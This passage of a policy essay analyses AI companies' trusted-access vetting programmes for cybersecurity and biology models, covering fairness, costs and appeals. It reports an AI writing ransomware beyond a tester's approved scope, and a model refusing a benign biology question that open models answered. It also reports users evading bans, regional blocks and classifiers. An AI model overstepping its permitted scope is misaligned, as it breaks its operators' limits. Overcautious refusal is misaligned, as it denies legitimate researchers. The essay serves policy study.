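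Anthropic never established that any of these people wanted to make a weapon. "We do not assert that they intended harm," it wrote. It withheld their names and countries, which the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* attributes partly to the company's uncertainty about their aims. Anthropic did establish that they had reached Claude from places where it doesn't offer the service, and it gave this as the reason for the bans in both toxin cases. The bans are evidence that these people evaded restrictions and did risky research, but not that Anthropic stopped an attack.

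Even a truthful applicant may not know what their work is for. The Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Judging applicants by their institution is also unreliable. Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

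Anthropic concludes that trusted access programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities, but its own cases suggest that these programmes have limits. If they had been in a supported country, several of the researchers in those cases could have truthfully named a real institution and a plausible medical purpose. A programme could still have checked their later requests against the declared project, but it would not have shown what they intended.

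### Stolen and resold credentials

A thief who steals an approved member's credentials also gets that member's approved access. Anthropic notes that the thief's activity then appears under the member's name, which helps the thief hide.

One French-speaking activist used only stolen API keys to attack European political parties, media and think tanks for a month in 2026, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Russian-speaking criminal stole keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. In all three cases, the keys came from Anthropic's customers, not its own systems.

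In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers. The data included dozens of working API keys and thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI services. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies one can skip the password and the multi-factor check. The phishing-resistant login that Anthropic requires protects the sign-in, but not a token stolen afterwards. The device and network rules for Red Team Access address that danger better. Defense Access has no stated device rule, so its members should set their own.

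Kirk also recommends spending caps and accepting a key only from known internet addresses. One organisation ran up a bill of nearly $1 million before it stopped the fraud, and a cap would have limited that bill. Okta favours short-lived credentials over permanent keys. The monitoring that Anthropic offers can detect some thefts.

Resellers offer access at 70% to 90% below the official price. Okta found 881 registered users at one of them, Poison Claude, which sold Opus and Sonnet models. There is no sign that it sold Mythos. Criminals who buy resold access may get a much weaker model than they paid for. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by researchers in Germany, which found that a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real one. But Qian also reports that a banned reseller can be replaced within hours, so companies can't rely on bans alone.

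### Open-weight models and the life of a restriction

Vetting achieves little if a rejected applicant can download a model that gives the same help. In July 2026, UK AISI compared open and closed models on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the institute's overall estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months in 2025.

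These figures probably understate the restricted models' lead, because the closed models in those two comparisons were on general sale and narrow tasks don't test whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. More than three months after Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, found that the open-weight Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models. But UK AISI also warned that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reported, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

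There is much less evidence on biology. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on both cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks. One evaluation of one model isn't enough to reliably estimate how far open-weight models lag in biology.

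Misusers already switch models when one refuses. In the chikungunya case, the researchers reached Claude through a platform whose operator returned under new identities within days of the ban. The operator then began sending biology prompts to more permissive models. The bird flu researcher used older, weaker Claude models because classifiers on the newer ones blocked that kind of work. Anthropic judged that the older models gave mainly clerical help, much less than a frontier model could have. A restriction can therefore reduce harm even if it only moves someone to a weaker model.

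Restrictions may also slow the progress of open models. Developers can improve a model by training it on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities this way, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic had seen no such attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but its report suggests that fake accounts on less protected models help to shorten the time a restriction stays effective.

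If open models are four to seven months behind, keeping a cybersecurity ability from the public gives defenders about that much time. They can use it well, as Mozilla did when it fixed 271 flaws in Firefox. Once an open model can do the same work, strict vetting mostly inconveniences honest applicants. Companies should compare each tier with the best open model every few months and relax the entry rules for abilities that are now freely available.

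A few months' delay helps less in biology, because developing a vaccine or drug usually takes much longer than fixing software, so other barriers have to remain after the restriction stops working. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may be able to recreate restricted biological tools from published research, or bypass safeguards built into them. It points to the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which could stop a dangerous project regardless of which model helped plan it. Upgraded screening software can detect some sequences that AI has disguised, but it will need regular updates.

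### How strict should a review be?

In this invented example, 10,000 people apply to a programme and 10 of them are malicious. The company can choose between two review processes.

| | Moderate review | Strict review |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate applicants rejected | 5% of 9,990 ≈ 500 | 20% of 9,990 = 1,998 |
| Malicious applicants admitted | 10% of 10 = 1 | 2% of 10 = 0.2 |

An average of 0.2 means one malicious entrant in every five rounds of this size. Compared with the moderate review, the strict one wrongly rejects about 1,498 more people and admits 0.8 fewer malicious ones:

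1,498 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1,870.

The strict review is worth it only if admitting one malicious user does more harm than wrongly rejecting about 1,870 honest ones. As with classifiers, because so few users are malicious, nearly all the people rejected under either review are honest.

Suppose that wrongly rejecting an applicant who does routine security work, such as analysing malware, costs them $2,000 in lost time. The strict review is then justified only if one malicious entrant would cause more than about $3.7 million of harm beyond what they could do with an open model. If the additional harm would be $500,000, the moderate review is better.

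With pathogens, the worst outcome is far larger and harder to reverse. Suppose a wrongful rejection costs a laboratory $20,000, which raises the threshold for strict review to about $37 million in expected harm per malicious entrant. If a malicious entrant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outbreak that costs $1 trillion, the expected harm is $1 billion, and strict review is clearly better. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $10 million, and moderate review is better. Nobody knows the probability, so the case for strict review depends on how much risk of catastrophe people will accept. Wrongly rejecting a vaccine researcher could also lead to deaths.

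How strict a review should be depends on more than the field. Attacks on power grids could do enough damage to justify a strict review for Specialized Access, while a biologist who wants help analysing harmless proteins may need only a moderate one.

The result also depends on how many applicants are malicious. With 100 instead of 10, the threshold falls from about 1,870 wrongful rejections to about 186. Stolen credentials raise it. If there are 10 malicious applicants and half of those rejected get in with someone else's login, 5.5 get in under the moderate review and 5.1 under the strict one. The strict review then keeps out only 0.4 more, and the threshold doubles from about 1,870 to about 3,750. A company with weak credential security may gain more by fixing that than by rejecting more applicants.

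### The figures companies would have to publish

To repeat the calculation with real inputs, outsiders would need these figures for each tier, with biology separate from cybersecurity:

- the number of applications, approvals and refusals
- the share of refusals that a second, independent reviewer would reverse, based on a random sample
- the share of test applications with false identities or stories that reviewers approved
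- an estimate of how many applicants are malicious, with the method behind it
- the number of members removed for confirmed misuse, and of approved accounts that someone stole or resold
- how far the tier's models outperform the best open-weight model on the restricted tasks
- estimates of the harm from a malicious entrant and from a wrongful refusal, with the assumptions behind them

A count of members caught misusing their access omits those who avoided detection. To test its vetting, a company could hire security testers to apply with invented credentials and see how many are approved. It still wouldn't know what share of real applicants are malicious, so a range would be a more honest estimate of how many misusers get in than a single figure.

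Companies may worry that a published pass rate would encourage attackers. They could give the exact rate to an independent auditor and publish only whether it is above or below a stated limit. Publishing the refusal rate is much less risky, because knowing that a programme turned down 20% of its applicants doesn't help anyone forge an application.

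## Judging whether a programme is fair

Nearly everyone a vetting process turns away is honest, so it matters who those people are and how the company treats them. These are separate questions. A company could publish its rules, apply them consistently and explain every refusal, yet still exclude every scientist who doesn't work at a university. It could also end up with a sensible mix of members through a process that nobody outside the company can check.

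Whether two applicants with equal need and equal risk have the same chance of getting access is a better test of fair distribution than whether a rule excludes more people from one group than from another. Anthropic's device rules for Red Team Access are harder for a small firm to meet than for a bank, but that alone doesn't make them unfair, because a stolen laptop is a real danger in either.

Outsiders would need refusal rates for each group to apply that test properly, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes them. The rules show who can't apply. Complaints show that some applicants run into problems, but not how common these problems are, because people rarely post on a forum when their application succeeds.

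### Groups that the rules may exclude

| Group | Rule | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | The higher cybersecurity tiers and most biology programmes accept only organisations | The rules themselves; anecdote about individual checks |
| New firms | Anthropic requires a year's registration from small testing firms without stronger proof | The rule itself |
| People without accepted identity papers | Both companies require government ID | The rules themselves; anecdote about failed checks |
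| Users of third-party platforms | The platform has to provide a link for applying to Anthropic's programme | Anecdote |
| Scientists outside rich countries or well-known institutions | Regional limits and checks on the institution | The rules themselves; no figures by country or institution |
| Foreign nationals | The US export order of June 2026 | Well documented, but the order has ended |

A tester who leaves a bank to work alone loses her Red Team Access, although she is no more dangerous than before. The companies have a reason for this rule, since a colleague may notice an employee misusing the model, while nobody supervises a freelancer. But this is a better reason for closer monitoring of freelancers than for refusing to consider them. Cost is another obstacle for individuals, since Anthropic requires those on a Pro plan to buy extra usage credits before they can use a Mythos model.

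Some employees don't fit either of OpenAI's routes. OpenAI requires individual applicants to turn on Advanced Account Security, which isn't available on enterprise-managed accounts. Employees whose company hasn't joined Daybreak therefore can't apply from a managed work account. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had been a member since April described having this problem. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account, but the new account failed verification even though the identity check had succeeded. This is one person's account, though the gap itself follows from OpenAI's rules.

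Anthropic's minimum age for small testing firms is the same whether their founders are experienced or complete beginners. The company was more flexible with its rare disease research grants, which took applications until August. That programme had a track for early-stage biotechnology firms, and Anthropic said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might qualify for exemptions. A reviewer learns more from assessing a young firm's project than from checking its registration date, though the assessment takes longer.

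Problems with identity papers can stop someone before a reviewer considers their work. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company can't make exceptions to its identity checks. OpenAI lists expired or damaged documents among the common reasons that checks on API organisations fail. A refugee with an expired passport may be unable to renew it, however strong their professional record. User complaints are less clear evidence that papers are the obstacle. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a certified bug bounty hunter, reported that checks of a national ID and passport kept failing. The cause may have been a software fault, because another user in the thread had trouble on Windows and Android but none on an Apple device.

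Developers who use Claude through another company's product also depend on that company for access. In *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security software complained that Claude had become almost unusable inside the programming tool Cursor. On its form, Anthropic told the developer to ask Cursor, which replied that it was working on a route to access and would offer it to Enterprise teams first. Anthropic now accepts applications for its two lower tiers through participating platforms. A developer whose platform doesn't take part can subscribe to Claude directly, but may have to pay twice or give up a familiar tool.

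In both fields, access depends partly on where applicants work. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in every country. Scientists in supported countries may still lack the evidence that reviewers prefer. A university with its own biosafety committee and a long list of publications is easy to verify, while a new public laboratory in a poorer country may work just as carefully but have little evidence to link to. Neither company has published figures showing whether such laboratories fare worse.

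The export order was the plainest failure of the equal-risk test, because it excluded people by nationality, whatever their work or record.

How much a refusal harms someone depends on what else they can use. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test by two researchers who wanted to know how saponin, a plant compound, breaks open human cells in a patient's sample so that the microbes' DNA is easier to read. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but four open-weight models answered. One of the researchers, an expert in the technique, scored the best answers, from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. The test used only one question and one judge. Still, exclusion from a trusted access programme may do very little harm to researchers with questions like this, though it does far more when the restricted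 model can do something that no open model can.

### Does early access help large firms commercially?

Early access can help a large firm fix its own software or improve what it sells. When Mozilla used an early version of Mythos to repair Firefox, everyone who uses the browser benefited. A security vendor that learns to use a new model months before its rivals may win customers from them, and the public gains less from that.

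Several of Project Glasswing's launch partners, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, sell security products. OpenAI's rules also favour established vendors. OpenAI doesn't let ordinary Daybreak members build their access into a product for customers, and refers them to its partner programme. A start-up with a better product idea would first have to become a partner.

The advantage is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. A study could compare the vendors' new contracts, before and after they got access, with those of similar firms that had to wait. Even then, CrowdStrike might have grown faster for other reasons. The AI companies could reduce the problem without such a study by first giving access for repairing widely used software, then opening commercial uses to all qualified vendors on the same day.

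Anthropic decides which life scientists get looser safeguards, and it has its own interests in biology because it has started to develop drugs. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes research partnerships with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb and Generate Biomedicines, and the company's own programmes on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Anthropic also has a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery.

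A start-up working on muscular dystrophy that applies for the Life Sciences Verification Program has to describe its project to Anthropic, which is looking for treatments for the same disease. There is no evidence that Anthropic has used an application for its own drug research or refused a competitor. But the start-up can't check, so it may write a vaguer application that is more likely to fail. Anthropic could largely remove the worry by barring its drug developers from seeing applications, barring its reviewers from drug development, and having an auditor confirm that both rules work.

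### The case for the companies

The companies' best argument against the charge of favouritism is that they can check much of the evidence they ask for. A CVE entry is the same public record whether it credits a famous firm or an unknown one. A reviewer who must work from a list of accepted proof has less room to favour friends, and an applicant who meets the list can point to it after a refusal. Anthropic's preference for public registries also favours people with verifiable work over people who describe themselves well.

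The possible harm also justifies some caution. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that professional scientists used Claude in ways that Anthropic feared could support biological weapons. A company can correct its mistake if it wrongly refuses a vaccine researcher, but it can't take back instructions that helped someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

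Restrictions may also let more people use a risky capability than would otherwise get it. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identity and purpose checks won't prevent all misuse, but argues that, together with other safeguards, they reduce the risk enough for OpenAI to offer riskier capabilities to more defenders. On this view, it is fair to compare the programme with what would happen if the company kept the model to itself.

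Access has widened. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to invited organisations in April, but by October it was offering newer Mythos models to approved individuals. In early September, IntuitionLabs described the Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only, but organisations can now apply through a portal. OpenAI has also begun to subsidise access, and its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from infrastructure operators, non-profits and open-source maintainers.

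The weakness of this argument is that the widening of access starts again with each new model. Individuals in Daybreak Blue, for example, still get the newest Astra with the standard safeguards. An independent researcher may therefore gain access every few months but always remain behind the large organisations.

### The case for the critics

Critics can object that the programmes test for reputation rather than trustworthiness, because a dishonest veteran may have all the certificates, credits and client references that an honest newcomer lacks.

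The early checks were also a weak barrier. Helton joined Anthropic's cybersecurity programme in April, within days of applying. His approval did not permit ransomware, but Claude Code wrote some for him anyway, and he concluded that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". Anthropic has since introduced stricter tiers, so the test may not describe the present programme. It still shows that a check can exclude honest people who lack the right documents while doing little to control the people it admits.

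Another objection is that private companies shouldn't decide alone who gets something with large public benefits. After the dispute over Fable 5's hidden limits, Lambert argued in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that Anthropic should have created a programme giving academics and non-profit researchers access without those limits. He saw no reason to exclude them, and took the policy as a sign that Anthropic trusts only itself to oversee frontier AI research. Anthropic doesn't seem to have done so, so academics whose requests about building frontier models are blocked have no equivalent of the Cyber Verification Program to apply to.

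For most software, companies can defend refusing a customer by saying that they choose their customers all the time, because the customer can buy from someone else. That defence is much weaker when only two or three companies have a model that can find flaws in a water utility's control system. If the utility is refused access, its customers bear the risk, and they had no part in the decision.

Refused applicants also can't see the evidence behind the restrictions. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, complains that outsiders can't inspect the tests Anthropic uses to measure biological risk. The biologist examined one of the company's other biology tests, BioMysteryBench, which researchers can download after a short application. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were from a mouse. Another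 asked which sample was contaminated with a particular bacterium, but the DNA in the sample marked as the correct answer matched a fungus.

The biologist conceded that some of these criticisms might be mistaken. BioMysteryBench measures skill at analysing data, so its errors are only indirect evidence about the quality of Anthropic's risk tests. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the risk tests in full, because questions about making a virus more dangerous could help someone do it. But it could show the tests to independent biologists under a confidentiality agreement and let the biologists publish their opinion of them.

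Members who lose their access can also be left not knowing why. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, several people complained that approvals they had held for weeks or months had disappeared. One wrote that support staff had asked for screen recordings containing highly sensitive information. The technical problem that removed some Daybreak Blue members' access may explain some of these complaints, but OpenAI's reply in the thread did not establish which ones.

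The companies have the stronger case on whether to check people at all, because unrestricted access to the most dangerous capabilities would be reckless. The critics make a better argument about what should happen after a refusal. An explanation and a second review would help an honest applicant, and neither requires the company to lower its standards.

### What a fair procedure would include

Public authorities have made similar decisions for much longer than AI companies, and administrative law reflects their experience. Two old rules of English law are that a decision-maker should hear the other side and that nobody should be a judge in their own case. In the US, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a federal agency that denies a written application to give prompt notice and briefly state its grounds. Before withdrawing a licence, an agency must normally tell the holder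 what they did wrong and let them put it right, unless the breach was wilful or public safety requires faster action. These laws bind governments, so they don't give a refused Daybreak applicant any rights against OpenAI.

The Santa Clara Principles apply similar ideas to private companies. A group of academics and civil society organisations wrote them in 2018 for social networks that remove posts and suspend accounts, and others helped expand them in 2021. Under them, a company should publish figures on its decisions, notify affected users and give reasons, and offer an appeal to a person who wasn't involved in the first decision. The principles also support independent review in some cases. The 2021 version calls for telling users when a government has taken part in a decision, which is relevant to Specialized Access.

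For biological tools, Carter and Butchello recommend criteria that are "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied". Together, these sources suggest seven requirements for a trusted access programme:

- The company publishes the evidence that an applicant needs.
- It gives clear notice of each decision.
- It gives reasons for a refusal or withdrawal.
- It decides by a stated deadline.
- A person who did not make the decision reviews it on request.
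- Someone independent of the company can review serious disputes.
- The company publishes figures on applications, refusals and appeals.

How thorough the procedure should be depends on what is at stake. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case on disability benefits, the US Supreme Court weighed the person's interest, the chance that an extra safeguard would prevent a mistake, and the burden on the government. By the same reasoning, a short explanation and a quick review could be enough for someone refused Defense Access, but a red team that loses access halfway through a client's test needs a much more thorough procedure.

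### How the programmes perform

The table covers Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, and OpenAI's Daybreak and Trusted Access for Biology Research. The requirement for a published standard or an available appeal counts as unmet if the company hasn't told applicants that one exists, since they can't use a right they don't know they have. "Unknown" means the company may meet a requirement for individual applicants without saying so publicly.

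| Requirement | Anthropic, cybersecurity | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, cybersecurity | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Met | Unmet | Partly met | Partly met |
| Notice | Met | Unknown | Partly met | Unknown |
| Reasons | Unknown | Unknown | Partly met | Unknown |
| Deadline | Partly met | Unknown | Unmet | Unmet |
| New human reviewer | Unmet | Unknown | Unmet | Unmet |
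| Independent review | Unmet | Unknown | Unmet | Unmet |
| Published statistics | Unmet | Unmet | Partly met | Unmet |

Anthropic's cybersecurity programme does best on criteria. Anthropic emails its decisions and lets applicants download a copy of their submission, which they can later use to show what the reviewer had. The programme's target times cover only the two lower tiers. Applicants can reapply, but Anthropic has not promised that a different person will review the case.

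Most entries for Anthropic's biology programme are unknown because organisations apply behind a login. The company may tell applicants more there, but someone still deciding whether to apply can't see that information, and neither can a critic who wants to check that Anthropic treats laboratories alike.

When a Daybreak member's plan or security settings no longer qualify, OpenAI notifies the member which requirement changed. Its explanations of failed verifications are much less clear. The on-screen message that forum users quoted covers both an identity the company couldn't verify and an ineligible account, so an applicant may not know which problem to fix. Some individuals can try again, but OpenAI describes no appeal. On timing, OpenAI wrote in August only that access depended on a broader review. The rating for statistics is "partly met" because there is a count of 2,000 approved organisations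 and workspaces, although the number of refusals would be more informative.

OpenAI's biology form lists the approved uses and what OpenAI has to verify, but gives no deadline and no way to contest a decision.

Both companies could meet several more requirements with their existing staff. A refusal to a small testing firm might read:

> We have not approved your firm for Red Team Access because your CVE credit is from 2021 and we only accept credits from the last two years. We have approved you for Defense Access. You can send newer evidence at any time, or ask for a review by someone who did not work on your application. We will answer within 14 days.

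The two-year limit is hypothetical. The firm can learn from this notice what to change, and the notice would help very few attackers because they could find the same limit in published criteria. If the real reason is intelligence that a hostile government controls the firm, the company can write only that it refused on security grounds. An independent reviewer with clearance should then see the full reason.

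### Remedies and what they would cost

A **university or professional body** could sponsor people who have no suitable employer. It would check a freelancer's record, agree to supervise the work and report any misuse. This would help the tester who left the bank. But a sponsor that accepted terms like OpenAI's might have to cover the cost of someone else's attack, and would probably choose people it already knew, so the freelancer would need a reputation with the sponsor instead of with OpenAI. A limit on the sponsor's liability and a published admission standard would make this fairer. Sponsorship suits security testing better than risky biology, where the sponsor would also have to inspect the laboratory.

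Newcomers could also earn wider access under **supervision**. A new firm might spend six months using the model only on test systems while a reviewer checks a sample of its work. Suppose that 500 newcomers each need two hours of review a month, at $100 an hour:

500 × 2 × 6 × $100 = $600,000.

That is $1,200 for each newcomer, less than the $2,000 that a wrongful refusal cost a routine applicant in the earlier example. But the company would pay for the review, while the applicant bears the cost of a refusal, so a company considering only its own budget may still prefer to refuse. Supervision also requires someone to read the newcomer's work, which some clients won't allow. And a patient attacker could behave well for six months, so the highest tiers would still need other checks.

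**Shared credentials** would save applicants from proving the same facts repeatedly. In the forum thread about failed Daybreak checks, the security researcher wrote that Anthropic's programme had verified them instantly. Both companies use Persona for identity checks, so a shared credential seems technically possible. It could confirm that a person's identity and certificates are genuine, and each company could still decide for itself whether to grant access.

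If companies share information about users, one mistake could spread to all of them. If Anthropic wrongly banned a researcher and shared the ban, the researcher could lose access to every leading model at once. An impostor could likewise get into several programmes with one false identity. Companies should therefore share confirmed facts and let the applicant see and correct them. They should share a ban only if it is for serious misuse, a person has reviewed the misuse, and the banned user can challenge the ban. They would also need legal advice, since competitors that jointly exclude customers may break competition law.

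An **outside appeals panel** would let refused applicants appeal to people who don't work for the company. Meta's Oversight Board shows that a technology company can accept binding decisions from such a body, at least on individual posts, but the board is expensive and hears only a tiny share of the appeals it receives. A panel for AI access would need experts in security and biology, some with security clearance, and a secure way to read applications. Several companies could share a panel and fund it through a fixed levy, so that no company could cut its funding after losing a case.

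The hardest question is what the panel could order. If it ordered access for someone who then attacked a hospital, the company would have supplied the model against its own judgement. Courts reviewing government decisions often avoid this problem by cancelling the decision and telling the authority to decide again properly. The panel could do the same, and require the company to use a new reviewer and answer specific objections. It could hear appeals over withdrawn access and refusals in the higher tiers, and leave appeals over Defense Access and Daybreak Blue to a second reviewer inside the company.
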